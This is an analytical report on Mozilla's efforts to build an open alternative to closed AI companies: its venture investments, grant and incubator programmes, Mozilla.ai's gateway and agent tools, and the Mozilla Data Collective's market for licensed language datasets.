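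This is plausible for a while, but the moat may protect Flyte better than it protects Union.ai. Flyte became a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, and anyone can run it without paying Union.ai. A large cloud company could offer it as a service and keep the revenue. That might help Mozilla's mission, since more people would use open software, but it would hurt Mozilla's fund, so the two goals of the double bottom line would conflict.

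Lelapa's licence for African language data reflects a different idea of openness. It draws on Māori data sovereignty, the principle that a people should control data about itself, and aims to let the communities behind a language share in the value others create from that data. The licence restricts use more than an ordinary open source licence does. Mozilla praises both approaches, although Lelapa's doesn't suit developers who want data without conditions.

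The founders also warned one another about "misaligned capital", investors who slowly push a company away from its purpose. Mozilla presents itself as the alternative, but its investments are too small to sustain a growing company. Fiddler needed ten other investors for its latest round. A founder who takes $300,000 from Mozilla at the start and $30 million from conventional funds later will probably listen more to the conventional funds.

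### Grants, fellowships and the incubator

The Mozilla Foundation takes no shares in return for its grants, so it can support work that will never make a profit. Its AI programmes date from 2019. They include the Responsible Computing Challenge, which supports the teaching of responsibility in computer science courses, and fellowships for people who work on AI's social effects. Mozilla has also supported EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open language models.

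Mozilla acknowledged in its strategy paper that much of this work had focused on the risks of technology, and said it now wanted to pay people to build things. It wrote that its programmes reached only a fraction of the world's public-interest technologists. It planned to make more technical grants together with other foundations.

Pindo is the best example of what a fellowship can lead to. Its founder, Remy Muhire, was a Mozilla fellow and worked on Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, before Mozilla Ventures invested in the company. That work with public speech data was evidently useful to Pindo, which builds voice services in African languages. One success doesn't prove that fellowships usually produce companies, and most fellows presumably have other aims.

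In 2025 the Mozilla Foundation opened an incubator, which it says offers grants, workshops, experienced mentors and publicity through MozFest. The Foundation argues that plenty of money goes to prototypes and early-stage companies but little to community projects that are past the prototype stage and have no plan for supporting themselves.

The incubator's group for 2026, Democracy x AI, funds tools that protect democratic institutions and public information from the harmful effects of AI. In its announcement, the Mozilla Foundation (2025) promised $50,000 each to ten projects and another $250,000 each to two finalists:

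10 × $50,000 + 2 × $250,000 = $1 million

The programme's grants come to $500,000 a year over two years, or about 2 percent of Mozilla's average annual spending on philanthropy since 2020. Most projects receive $50,000, which would not pay one experienced American software engineer for a year, though it would go further in many other countries. The two finalists, with $300,000 each, could hire a small team.

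STGM's *Democracy and artificial intelligence incubation program*, a notice for applicants, set a deadline of 16 March 2026 for first proposals and said 12 months of support would start in June. If the Foundation kept to this timetable, the projects were halfway through their support in December 2026, and it is too early to judge them. Applicants had to make at least part of their code open source or commit to doing so during the grant. This is a sensible condition for such small grants, because others can take over the open-source code if a project runs out of money.

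Even if these grants succeeded completely, they would do little to weaken OpenAI or Anthropic. A tool that helps voters recognise false information is valuable, but it doesn't replace ChatGPT, and its makers may well use a closed model to build it. The grants should be judged by their effect on democracy.

The Foundation seems to have concluded that grants and advice are not enough to bring projects into regular use. In November 2026 it advertised for someone to lead a new Mozilla Studio, which will help public-interest technology move from prototype to lasting adoption. According to Jobmeerkat's *VP, Mozilla Studio* (2026), the new head will take over existing projects, including AI initiatives, set targets for their use, and decide which to extend or stop. The Foundation wants someone familiar with recoverable grants, which recipients repay if they can, and with forms of ownership such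 as cooperatives.

The advertised salary of $284,000 to $431,000 is as much as six to nine of the initial democracy grants combined. That looks extravagant, but it could be money well spent if the Studio gets even two or three tools into wide use.

### Whether small stakes add up

In 2022 Surman told TIME that even ten successful responsible products from Mozilla would not be enough: "we need 100. We need 1,000." The fund would help some founders become "the next Firefox" and encourage other investors to follow. Backing 1,000 companies at its average cheque would cost Mozilla between $282 million and $636 million, so the plan depends on other investors.

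Some other investors are moving in a similar direction. At the February 2026 discussion, Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network, which invests in socially useful technology, described a planned fund for checking the safety of AI and detecting fraud. Nothing suggests that Mozilla's example prompted the plan. Such a fund would mostly finance companies like Fiddler and Trail, which make AI safer to use without changing who supplies the models.

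Katy Knight, who heads the charitable funder Siegel Family Endowment, said at the same event that funders like these had too little capital to compete with the large technology companies. "It can't be competition. We will lose," she said. She wanted them to combine their work so that they could achieve more together than separately.

Using products from Mozilla's portfolio, a company could adapt an open-weight model with Oumi, run it with Union.ai, test it with Galtea, monitor it with Fiddler and document it with Trail. Together, these products cover much of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell as a package. But the customer would have to deal with five suppliers and make their products work together, and Krikorian blames this inconvenience for the success of closed AI. Mozilla can introduce the founders to one another, as it did in Barcelona, but it owns only a few percent of each company and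 can't make them agree on common interfaces. Each company will earn more if its product also works well with Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra.

A sale would test Mozilla's influence most severely. Venture investors get their money back when a company goes public or is sold, and the buyers who can pay the most for a good AI tool are large technology companies and the leading AI labs. If OpenAI offered $500 million for one of these start-ups, the founders and largest investors would decide. Shareholders' agreements often contain a "drag-along" clause, which lets a sufficient majority force the other shareholders to sell on the same terms. Mozilla could argue and vote against the sale, but if it went through, Mozilla would probably receive $7 million to $16 million. That would be a good return for the fund, but OpenAI would own a tool that Mozilla had helped create as an alternative.

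A side letter might give Mozilla more power if it required the company to consult Mozilla before a sale or to keep its software open. A founder would have to accept such a term early on, when $300,000 still matters to the company, and later investors might insist on removing it because it could lower the sale price.

The software's licence offers better protection than the shares. If OpenAI bought Oumi, it could stop publishing new versions, but anyone could keep using and improving the code already released. Flyte is even safer, because it would remain with the Linux Foundation if someone bought Union.ai and got its staff, customers and paid service. Someone would still have to pay for Flyte's development, though, and a project that loses its main programmers can decline quickly. A product available only as a hosted service has no such protection, and a new owner could close it or tie it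 to its own models.

Mozilla could do more for its cause by asking start-ups to publish their essential code, or to place it with an independent foundation, than by trying to buy slightly larger stakes in them. The Mozilla Foundation already asks for open code in return for a $50,000 grant.

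## Mozilla.ai and its tools for developers

Krikorian's plan to make open AI as simple to use as a single API call depends mainly on Mozilla.ai, which writes the software for it. Mozilla owns the company and so doesn't have to bargain with it over open code, but Mozilla.ai decided to keep its first commercial product closed.

### From research lab to start-up

Mozilla launched Mozilla.ai in 2023 under Moez Draief, its first managing director, according to AI Engineer's *Mozilla.ai*, a profile on the website of a conference series. The Mozilla Foundation put in $30 million. John Dickerson, who took over as chief executive in March 2025, says in SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025) that the company began as "more of a pure R&D lab". His job was to turn it into a business with revenue and outside investors. Dickerson had been a computer science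 professor at the University of Maryland, where he worked on matching kidney donors with patients, and had co-founded Arthur, a company that monitors AI systems.

Dickerson told SiliconANGLE that a commercial product would come out in October 2025 and that he would seek a first large round of venture capital in early 2026. The product that fits his description, Octonous, was due to enter beta testing only in February 2026. There is no sign of the funding round. In late August AI Engineer mentioned only the original $30 million and described a business still "working toward product-market fit", meaning a product that enough customers want. Mozilla had promised in January to invest more in Mozilla.ai, so the company may not run out of money soon, but it still depends on its parent.

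Mozilla.ai also seems to have lost its chief executive. Mozilla listed Dickerson as chief executive in June 2026, and AI Engineer still did in August. By 23 November nobody from Mozilla.ai sat on the group's leadership council. In early December Mozilla named only a chief of staff, Sally Coome, and a vice president of engineering, Alejandro Gonzalez, as Mozilla.ai's leaders, with Krikorian and Surman as its board. A vacancy won't help the company attract outside investors, who judge a young company largely by the people who run it.

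### The tools

Most of Mozilla.ai's free tools put a common interface in front of competing products, so that programmers don't have to rewrite their software when they want to switch to another supplier's.

The library any-llm does this for large language models (LLMs). Mozilla.ai first released it in July 2025, with *Introducing any-llm*. A programmer calls one function and names the supplier and model in a short piece of text, such as "mistral/mistral-small-latest". The library then translates the request into the supplier's format, using the supplier's official software where possible, according to *any-llm by mozilla-ai*, an entry in SourcePulse's directory of open source projects. *Run Any LLM with a Single API*, the announcement of version 1.0, says the same call will reach OpenAI's models, Claude, Mistral's models or one on the programmer's own computer. The library runs inside the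 programmer's software, and its product page, *any llm*, says it needs no extra server.

Mozilla.ai tried the same approach with any-agent, an interface to several frameworks for building agents. In January Mozilla still listed it among the achievements of 2025. Mozilla.ai has since "softly deprecated" it, as AI Engineer's *John Dickerson* notes, and directs developers to its own small framework, tinyagent. *Introduction*, part of the company's documentation, describes tinyagent as built on any-llm. Tinyagent is simpler, but it doesn't let developers move between other people's frameworks as any-agent did.

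Guardrails are filters, often small AI models, that check text for harmful content or for hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. With any-guardrail, programmers can replace one filter with another and get results in the same format, its maintainer writes in *Using Octonous as an AI Safety Engineer*. A fourth tool, mcpd, manages the outside tools that an agent may use. Agents often reach these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. Dickerson complained to SiliconANGLE that people who pick such a tool from a public list have no idea whether they can trust it, so Mozilla.ai started its own curated list with mcpd.

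llamafile works differently. It packs a model's weights and the software that runs them into one file, which a user can start on an ordinary computer without installing anything. Mozilla.ai took the project over from another Mozilla programme and rebuilt its core from scratch for version 0.10.0 in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Llamafile, Mozilla’s portable LLM runner, gets GPU support and a rebuilt core*. The file contains a copy of llama.cpp, an independent open source program, and can only run models which that copy supports. Mozilla.ai admits in *llamafile v0.10.5* that keeping up with llama.cpp is "the real bottleneck".

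Version 0.10.5 can run Ternary Bonsai 27B, a model that fits 27 billion weights into 6 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight it would need 54. Each weight in a ternary model can take only three values, so it needs very little space:

6 × 8 / 27 ≈ 1.8 bits per weight

Llamafile comes closest of these tools to what Krikorian means by owning AI, because someone who has the file needs no supplier.

Mozilla.ai's two main products are Otari and Octonous. Otari is a gateway, a server that sits between a company's programs and its model suppliers and controls access, spending and routing. Mozilla.ai offers the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and launched a hosted version, Otari.ai, in May 2026. Octonous is for office workers, who describe a task in plain language and let an agent carry it out in applications such as Slack and Notion. According to Mozilla.ai's *Octonous*, the agent can read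 whatever its user has given it access to, but needs approval before it sends, posts or changes anything. The user can also edit a message before it goes out. This works well when the user is present, but an automation scheduled to run while they are away has to wait for them or act on permission given in advance.

### One request from program to model and back

Mozilla.ai's tutorial *Use the Otari Gateway with OpenCode* connects OpenCode, a coding agent, to Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot that Mozilla.ai hosts. With the other functions of Otari added, a request travels like this:

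1. OpenCode puts the programmer's question and the relevant code into a request in OpenAI's format. It sends this to Otari with a key that Otari has issued, and names the model as `mzai:moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6`. The part before the colon identifies the supplier.
2. In a program of their own, developers can call any-guardrail before this step, to stop a request that contains planted instructions.
3. Otari looks up whose key it is. It refuses the request if that person has sent too many in the last minute or has used up their budget.
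4. Otari fetches the supplier's real key, which the programmer never sees.
5. any-llm translates the request and forwards it. If the supplier is down, a fallback rule can send the request to another one.
6. The model starts to answer. If it needs to search the web or run some code, Otari does this on its behalf, running the code in an isolated container, and returns the result so that the model can continue.
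7. Otari counts the tokens, calculates the cost and passes the answer back in OpenAI's format. The developer's program can check it with a second guardrail before anyone reads it.

In the tutorial, two sessions used 8,621 tokens and cost one cent. This shows that the meter works, but real programming sessions can easily use a hundred times as many tokens.

The safety check is the least certain part of the chain. Mozilla.ai wrote in *Otari*, its launch post for the gateway, that guardrails were still to come. *What is an LLM control plane?*, another post on the company's blog, lists them among the things Otari handles. A developer would do well to check that a filter is running.

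Mozilla.ai overstates the privacy of its Otari gateway. *Own your AI Stack*, a product page for Otari, says that prompts and responses "never reach Otari servers". That is true if a company runs the gateway itself and sends its requests to another supplier. In the tutorial, however, every request goes to Otari's hosted address and Mozilla.ai also runs the model, so the text must reach its servers, even if it stores only token counts, model names and times. *What is an LLM control plane?* acknowledges the risk more clearly, calling such a gateway the most sensitive point in a company's AI system.

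### What changes with an open-weight model

The first example in *otari*, the guide that comes with the code, requests the model `openai:gpt-4o`. To use Kimi instead, a programmer changes only that name.

Getting equally good results takes more work. Mozilla.ai points out in its *Otari* launch post that OpenAI and Anthropic sell many services along with their models, and that a customer who moves to an open-weight model loses them. Otari replaces several:

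| Lost with the closed supplier | Replacement in Otari |
|---|---|
| Running code | A Python environment in an isolated container |
| Web search | The free search tool SearXNG, or a paid service of the customer's choice |
| Speech recognition and image generation | Connections to separate models, in OpenAI's format |
| Cheap processing of jobs that can wait | A queue, also in OpenAI's format |

This is probably the most useful thing Mozilla.ai has built for open models, since the missing services are a good example of the deployment trouble developers reported in Mozilla's survey. On its current site, *The Open Source LLM Control Plane*, the company goes further, claiming that web search and code execution bring open-weight models "close to frontier capability". It gives no test results there, and the example beside the claim leaves the model's name and cost blank. Some improvement is likely,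 because search supplies a model with facts and running code lets it check its work. But neither will make up for weak planning on a long task, and Claude can use the same tools.

Even with a common interface, developers still have to test each model they switch to and fix the problems they find. A model may respond badly to instructions that a programmer has spent months adjusting for another one, or make mistakes when it calls a tool.

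Memory can also make it harder to switch models. Mozilla.ai warns, in a summary listed on its blog with *How to plug an open-weight model into your coding agent*, that closed models are becoming "more tightly coupled to proprietary state, memory and execution environments". A company that has used an agent for a year can redirect its requests to a new model in a minute, but if the agent's supplier keeps the record of what it learned, the new model will start without that record. The leading labs can add such features faster than Mozilla.ai can write replacements.

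### What a switch can save

Suppose a company uses AI to draft replies to 100,000 customer emails a month. Each reply takes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, for a monthly total of 300 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens.

Corefix's *Models*, a price table from spring 2026, lists Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. CloudSigma, a hosting company, lists the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output.

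Claude Haiku 4.5: 300 × $1 + 50 × $5 = $550 a month

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 300 × $0.15 + 50 × $0.60 = $75 a month

The company saves $475 a month, or 86 percent, if both models do the job. DeepSeek would have to produce almost 17 times as many output tokens to cost as much as Claude. The customer can also switch to another host, such as W&B. At the prices in W&B's *Token-Based Pricing*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost $92.50 a month for the same work.

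A model isn't cheap just because it's open, though. CloudSigma charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which comes to $1,100 a month, twice the price of Claude Haiku. Most of the saving comes from choosing a small, inexpensive model for simple work.

The effort of switching matters a great deal at this scale. If it takes ten days of a programmer's time at $800 a day, the company needs almost 17 months to recover the cost, compared with less than two months if it takes one day. Using any-llm can shorten the rewriting but not the testing.

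### Who uses the tools

llamafile is by far the best known. On 1 November 2026 it had 26,500 stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, according to Star History's *mozilla-ai/llamafile*. Developers had also made 1,700 copies of the project to work on themselves. The other figures in the table are SourcePulse's, including those in SourcePulse's *otari by mozilla-ai*, and date from soon after each project began.

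| Tool | Stars | Age when counted | Stars per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| llamafile | 26,500 | 38 months | about 700 |
| any-llm | 1,548 | 6 months | about 260 |
| any-agent | 832 | 4 months | about 210 |
| Otari | 267 | 3 months | about 90 |

A star is just a bookmark, so these counts measure interest rather than use. Still, it is a little discouraging that Otari, the company's current focus, gained stars most slowly, though it may have caught up since.

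Better evidence of demand is scarce. LangChain, which makes a popular framework for AI applications, includes any-llm in its documentation, but the code for the connection is in Mozilla.ai's own repository. The listing makes any-llm available to a large audience, but it isn't evidence that the audience wants it. The published case studies of Octonous are by Mozilla.ai's own employees, including a product manager and a safety engineer. The company does not appear to publish download counts, customer numbers or revenue.

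Mozilla.ai has kept releasing software. It launched Otari in May and presented it again in July, in *Introducing Otari*, with automatic failover and ready-made tools for agents. By the autumn it had offered Mistral Large 4 on the model's release day and was selling subscriptions to open-weight models. The subscriptions could become its first regular income.

### Rival gateways and the labs' own standards

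Otari has many competitors, including OpenRouter and the open source project LiteLLM. SourcePulse's *any-agent by mozilla-ai* shows that Mozilla.ai's own any-agent relied on LiteLLM to reach model suppliers. In *Comparing Open Source LLM Gateways*, NetFoundry, which has its own gateway, objects that Kong's product is complicated for anyone who doesn't already use Kong, and that Cloudflare's is easy to set up but sends all traffic through Cloudflare. Otari avoids the Cloudflare problem because a company can run it on its own machines. Its tools for open-weight models are also an attraction, though the Apache licence allows any competitor to copy them.

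Mozilla.ai emphasises its independence and says it has "no models or platforms to sell", but in its launch post for Otari.ai it calls the product a "hosted platform" and offers access to closed and open models for a price per token. The company can fairly say that it doesn't train models, so it has less reason than OpenAI or Google to steer customers towards a particular one.

The leading labs developed many of the formats and protocols these gateways use. Otari accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and developers following its guide send their first request with OpenAI's own programming library. A Mozilla.ai engineer's PyPI packages include one for OpenResponses, a specification based on a newer OpenAI interface. MCP, on which mcpd depends, came from Anthropic, and Google released a similar protocol that lets agents communicate with each other. Dickerson praised Anthropic and Google for these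 protocols.

This doesn't fit well with Krikorian's picture of companies that close every layer they own. The companies have opened the connections between models and tools, presumably because a model is worth more when it works with everyone's tools. Memory and hosted services, which do more to keep customers from switching, have mostly stayed closed.

### Easy switching works in both directions

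In *The Control Layer*, Mozilla.ai presents Otari as its answer to the "consolidation of power in a small number of providers". The economic reasoning behind this is simple. A customer will stay with a closed model as long as it costs no more than

price of the open model + extra value of the closed model + cost of switching

Suppose Claude's better replies are worth $200 a month to the company with the emails, and switching costs $8,000, or $333 a month over two years. The limit is then $75 + $200 + $333 = $608, so the company keeps paying Anthropic $550. If a tool reduces the cost of switching to $800, the limit falls to about $308, and Anthropic would have to cut its price by 44 percent to keep the customer.

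The best argument for Mozilla.ai's work is that thousands of small customers together might make Anthropic change its prices, which one can't do alone, even if only some of them left. This applies only where open models are nearly as good as Claude. If Claude's advantage were worth $1,000 a month, easier switching would lower the limit from about $1,408 to $1,108, and the company would stay in either case. Easy switching therefore threatens the leading labs' income from routine work much more than their income from difficult work.

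Mozilla.ai's tools also help OpenAI and Anthropic. A team that has used Kimi for months can try GPT-6.2 Astra by changing the model name, and Otari.ai will sell it access to closed models without a separate account. Some companies hesitate to build on Claude because they fear being locked in, and a gateway removes that fear. Others will use Otari only to switch between OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition between the two may lower prices for customers, but the money still goes to the companies Mozilla wants to weaken.

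Octonous is the clearest case. When its open beta began, its built-in models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which *Octonous Open Beta* calls "all three major LLM providers." Users can connect an open-weight model themselves, but most people accept what a product offers them, especially office workers who don't know the differences between models. Mozilla.ai already hosts open-weight models for Otari, so it could have included one in Octonous. Without one, a successful Octonous would have brought the leading labs more business.

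Otari's effect depends on which models customers choose. Mozilla.ai can see some of these choices because the hosted service records the model's name for every request. A rising share of requests to open-weight models would be encouraging, particularly from customers who had used closed ones before. Growth in total traffic would not show a shift to open-weight models, since the added requests could all be going to Claude.

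A gateway can also become a new source of dependence, because every program in the company sends its requests there. Otari's open licence limits this risk by letting customers keep running the last published version themselves. Dickerson planned no such protection for users of the commercial platform.

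## The Mozilla Data Collective and its market for training data

Gateways such as Otari make it easier to change models, but no model works well in a language that barely appears in its training data. Developers have copied much of that data from the web, usually without asking the people who wrote or recorded it. EM Lewis-Jong, who founded and runs the Mozilla Data Collective, considers this the "original sin" of many AI tools (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). The Collective is Mozilla's main project for the data layer of the AI stack, and its website lets organisations share or sell datasets on terms they set.

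The web also covers few languages well. Lewis-Jong told Cullen (2026), in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, that ten languages account for 80 percent of its content. The Gates Foundation warned that if a pregnant woman in Malawi says her "water has broken", a model might translate this to mean that she had "thrown away water". Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged to Pollard that the company's products lag in many African languages.

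Thousands of languages have little material on the web, so asking permission to use it would not fill these gaps. Someone has to record the speakers first. Companies can pay for recordings, but Lewis-Jong objects to how little they often pay. A student might sell unlimited use of their voice for a few hundred pounds, without knowing that a platform will rent it out on contracts worth hundreds of thousands.

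### From Common Voice to the Collective

Mozilla began collecting speech in 2017 with Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud or answer questions. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025) reports more than 30,000 hours of recordings in 300 languages, while Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025) lists about 140 languages for the same number of hours. The Foundation's release also gives two figures for the number of contributors, over a million in one place and 750,000 in another.

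Volunteers can correct some of the web's imbalance between languages. In the spring 2026 catalogue of the Mozilla Data Collective, Common Voice's read speech takes up 98 gigabytes in Pashto and 88 gigabytes in English.

Mozilla released these recordings under CC0, which waives all of the owner's rights and lets anyone use the data for any purpose. Generative AI made some contributors less comfortable with that. According to Gillin, communities began to ask who benefits when a few powerful companies absorb open data. Some still preferred full openness, while others wanted payment or at least a say in how the data was used.

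Alek Tarkowski of the think tank Open Future explains the reasoning behind their unease in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (2026), a report that the Mozilla Foundation commissioned. Tarkowski argues that offering an open dataset to everyone on the same terms favours the stronger party. A multinational company has the computing power, staff and capital to turn the dataset into a product before a researcher in Nairobi can, and it may take over the local market before anyone local can enter it.

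Mozilla opened a test version of the Collective on 17 September 2025 and launched it officially on 6 November. Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation has offered Common Voice datasets only there, to people who create an account and accept the terms. These requirements fit poorly with CC0, which waives copyright in the recordings. Mozilla can now see who downloads the recordings, but it has little control over how they are used, and people who downloaded them in the previous eight years can keep using their copies without conditions.

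In January 2026 Mozilla promised to expand the Collective, which had launched with over 300 datasets. By May it had more than 600, and 190 organisations were sharing data on it. The datasets are somewhat less varied than their number suggests, because each language in Common Voice has at least one entry of its own.

### A British company under Mozilla's control

The Collective began as a project of the Mozilla Foundation. In May 2026 the Foundation announced that the Collective had become a separate company in the United Kingdom, which the Foundation calls a "mission-locked" social enterprise (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). According to Pollard, the company is now a subsidiary of Mozilla.org.

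Lewis-Jong told Gillin that the company's purpose is part of its governance "at multiple levels" and that its survival depends on its mission as well as its finances: "If we don't hit our mission stage gates, we don't get to exist." The structure is meant to avoid both the difficulty charities have paying for large infrastructure and the pressure on venture-backed companies to grow. It also gives Mozilla much more control over the Collective than over the start-ups in its venture fund, since nobody can sell the Collective to OpenAI over Mozilla's objections.

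Mozilla lists three directors: Lewis-Jong, Mozilla's chief operating officer Amy Keating, and Nabiha Syed, who heads the Foundation. All three come from within Mozilla, so the communities that supply data have no obvious say in how it runs the platform, though they can decide what happens to their own datasets.

The Foundation committed up to $10 million to the Mozilla Data Collective and had paid out half of it by May. On 18 September the Collective announced that it had raised $5 million, that its datasets covered more than 450 languages, and that it had exceeded its annualised revenue milestone.

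The $5 million equals the part of the Foundation's commitment that was still unpaid in May. It may be the same money, in which case the Collective had not yet won over an outside funder. If it is new money, the Collective has up to $15 million in all. Mozilla evidently kept control either way, because Pollard described the company as a Mozilla.org subsidiary three days after the announcement. The $5 million is modest for this business. *Mundo announces $24 million USD to help tackle AI’s “next frontier”* (Nichols, 2026) reports that a Vancouver start-up that supplies training data announced nearly five times as much in the same month.

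The revenue milestone is harder to interpret, since a company can set such a milestone at any level. The Collective had also had little time to make sales, because it introduced paid datasets on 30 July, seven weeks before it announced the funding (Mozilla Data Collective, 2026). If the revenue came from those sales, the company was projecting annual revenue from less than two months of data.

### One dataset from upload to use

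The Bamun language, also called Shupamem, is spoken in western Cameroon. In the early 1980s a research project led by Prince Kum'a Ndumbe III recorded people there talking about German colonial rule. Abdou Salam Ntieche Fifen transcribed the interviews in 2017, translated them into French and later matched the two texts line by line. The result is the Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bamun-French Parallel Corpus 2.0* (2026), which has 4,444 lines and about 50,000 Bamun tokens.

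The 4,444 lines are far too few to train a Bamun translation system from scratch, which usually takes millions of sentence pairs. A Persian news collection on the same platform is about a thousand times as large. But the Bamun lines are enough to test how well a model translates the language, and they can help adapt a model already trained on related languages.

To upload such a dataset, an organisation opens an account and describes the data in a standard form. Under the Mozilla Data Collective's (2025) terms, data providers keep ownership and must guarantee that they hold the necessary rights and consents. Lewis-Jong told Gillin that staff review every organisation and dataset and reject copyrighted material if the uploader lacks the rights to it.

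The speakers could hardly have consented to machine learning. Germany lost Cameroon in 1916, so anyone who could describe German rule from memory in the early 1980s was already old. Few if any can still be alive to be asked, so the Institute decides on their behalf. This may be the best anyone can do, but it means that "community control" sometimes amounts to control by a research institution.

The uploader then chooses a licence. The catalogue includes very different ones:

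| Dataset | Licence | What users may do |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, Pashto | CC0 | Anything |
| Brazilian research on disinformation | CC BY | Anything, if they credit the source |
| Persian news from Radio Farda | CC BY-NC-SA | Non-commercial work, with credit, sharing adaptations on the same terms |
| Bamun-French corpus | NOODL, with extra conditions | Research only |

Chijioke Okorie, Melissa Omino and their colleagues designed NOODL, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, to address the problem Tarkowski describes for African language data. Users in developing countries (those the World Bank doesn't class as high-income) may use the data if they give credit and share adaptations under the same licence. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the data's owner chooses, such as money, computing power or training. In *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*,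 Omino explains that a Brazilian could just use the data, but a "multi-million dollar tech company" would have to negotiate.

The licence sets terms by users' country rather than their wealth. Tarkowski points out that China is in the group with lenient terms, so Moonshot would get the same terms as a student in Yaoundé, while two people starting a company in Paris would have to negotiate. Lelapa, the African AI company in Mozilla's venture portfolio, responded to a similar worry with its own licence, which separates Africa from the rest of the world.

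In April 2026 Tarkowski described NOODL as a licence used for only one dataset, a collection of Dholuo speech from Kenya. By then the Institute had applied it to at least three more, including the Bamun corpus. That is still very few. A licence that requires separate negotiations will never spread as easily as one that people can use without asking.

The Institute also added conditions to the Bamun corpus that are stricter than NOODL. They allow only research and scientific use, forbid re-hosting, and rule out generative AI and derivative works unless the legal owner gives permission. They stop a Cameroonian company as well as OpenAI from using the corpus to build a commercial translator. The scope of the generative AI ban is also unclear, because the Institute intends the corpus for training and testing machine learning models, and modern translation systems generate text. A strict reader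 could conclude that the ban covers the corpus's intended use.

Conditions can also change between versions. The Institute of African Digital Humanities required users of the earlier, smaller version of its *Bamun-French Parallel Corpus* (2025) to help develop machine translation for Bamun. It dropped this requirement three months later.

To get the data, a researcher needs an account and must accept the owner's licence. The Mozilla Data Collective (2025) also forbids all downloaders from identifying the speakers. Since May 2026, owners have been able to ask how the data will be used and approve each download themselves.

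The Institute's listing shows no price. If it charged $2,000 for a commercial licence, the buyer would pay

$2,000 + 5% × $2,000 = $2,100

The Institute would receive the full $2,000 and the Collective $100. This is generous to data owners, but such a small fee can hardly sustain a platform. To recover the $5 million the Foundation had paid out by May, the Collective would need $100 million in sales, or 50,000 such licences. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that the fee only covers costs. The company may earn more by arranging new data for customers. It lets developers request datasets that don't exist yet, and Lewis-Jong mentioned turning down work that broke its rules on paying data workers.

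The early sellers included Pangeanic and TAUS, two established language technology businesses, and Karya, which pays people in India to produce data. Pangeanic describes the data on offer as voice, text, images and video. These three sellers look more like suppliers to the AI industry than like the villages and language groups in Mozilla's publicity.

### Who enforces the conditions

If someone breaks the licence, it is up to the owner to enforce it. Under the November 2025 terms, the Collective is not a party to the licence and has no duty to monitor users or sue them, though it can close their accounts. The owner also gives up any claim against Mozilla over a user's misconduct. For other claims, the terms cap Mozilla's liability to the owner at $100 or the amount the owner paid it in the previous year, whichever is greater. Uploaders pay nothing, so their cap is $100.

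Such clauses are common on websites, but they are a weakness in a platform whose main promise is control, because the Institute would have trouble proving that a lab had trained a closed model on 4,444 lines of Bamun. The Foundation lists several technical protections, including watermarks and user-specific tags. If every downloader receives a slightly different copy, the owner can tell who leaked one, but finding a mark in a trained model is much harder. Lewis-Jong admits that the safeguards don't get the Collective "to a zero chance of bad actors".

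The terms also make Mozilla the exclusive host of any dataset stored on its servers, unless the owner opts out. This probably helps prevent stray copies, but it makes owners more dependent on Mozilla. Mozilla could have made non-exclusive hosting the default, in keeping with its aim that people own their AI instead of renting it.

### Whether licensed data weakens the large companies

Lewis-Jong says that data is power and should belong to those who create it. Owners can use that power to influence OpenAI or Anthropic only if they have data the companies need and can't easily get elsewhere. Ordinary English text rarely meets that condition, because the leading companies collected vast amounts of it before many people objected and have already trained models on it.

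Lewis-Jong expects more demand for licensed data because Article 53 of the EU's AI Act makes companies account for what they train on. But stricter rules could also strengthen established companies such as OpenAI, because a start-up that has to license everything from the beginning would face a cost that OpenAI largely avoided when it was small.

Price is another problem for smaller organisations. A $50,000 speech dataset would use up the entire initial grant of a project in the Mozilla Foundation's democracy incubator, but it would be a negligible expense for Anthropic. Large companies can also outbid smaller ones for exclusive rights and afford lawyers to negotiate a licence such as NOODL.

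Because data is not used up when someone buys it, owners who avoid exclusive deals can sell a dataset to Anthropic and also give it to a local university. Charging rich users and giving poor ones free access is better for small developers than charging everyone, and better for the owner than giving everything away. This moves some money from AI companies to communities, though probably not enough to change what those companies can do.

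Owners can also refuse to deal with certain kinds of organisation, whatever price they offer. But a large company can make its own recordings instead. Google has been funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech across India, according to Pollard, five times as much as Common Voice has gathered in all languages. A single museum or research group therefore has little bargaining power, though a language community that acts together has more, because no company can record a language without its speakers. The Collective lets co-operatives and trusts manage datasets, which could make joint bargaining easier.

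The effect on open source developers depends on the terms data owners choose. In *Open Home Foundation TTS Datasets on Mozilla Data Collective*, a post about voice data for home assistants, santiiim complains that for many languages training data either doesn't exist or comes with licences that open projects can't use. The Open Home Foundation's datasets on the platform help with that problem. But a developer like the Allen Institute, which publishes its models' training data, couldn't comply with the Bamun corpus's ban on re-hosting.

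The case for Mozilla's approach is strongest for languages with hardly any other data. Developers used Common Voice recordings to build a voice chatbot that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their legal rights to land, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Someone who can't read, or whose language Claude handles badly, may have no good commercial alternative.

But the chatbot's makers used data that volunteers had given away, so its success is evidence for Common Voice, not for the market. Paid datasets have been available only since July, too short a time for a comparable example. A market may be able to pay for recordings that volunteers would never make, especially in specialised fields such as medicine. It could also discourage volunteers who begin to wonder why others get paid.

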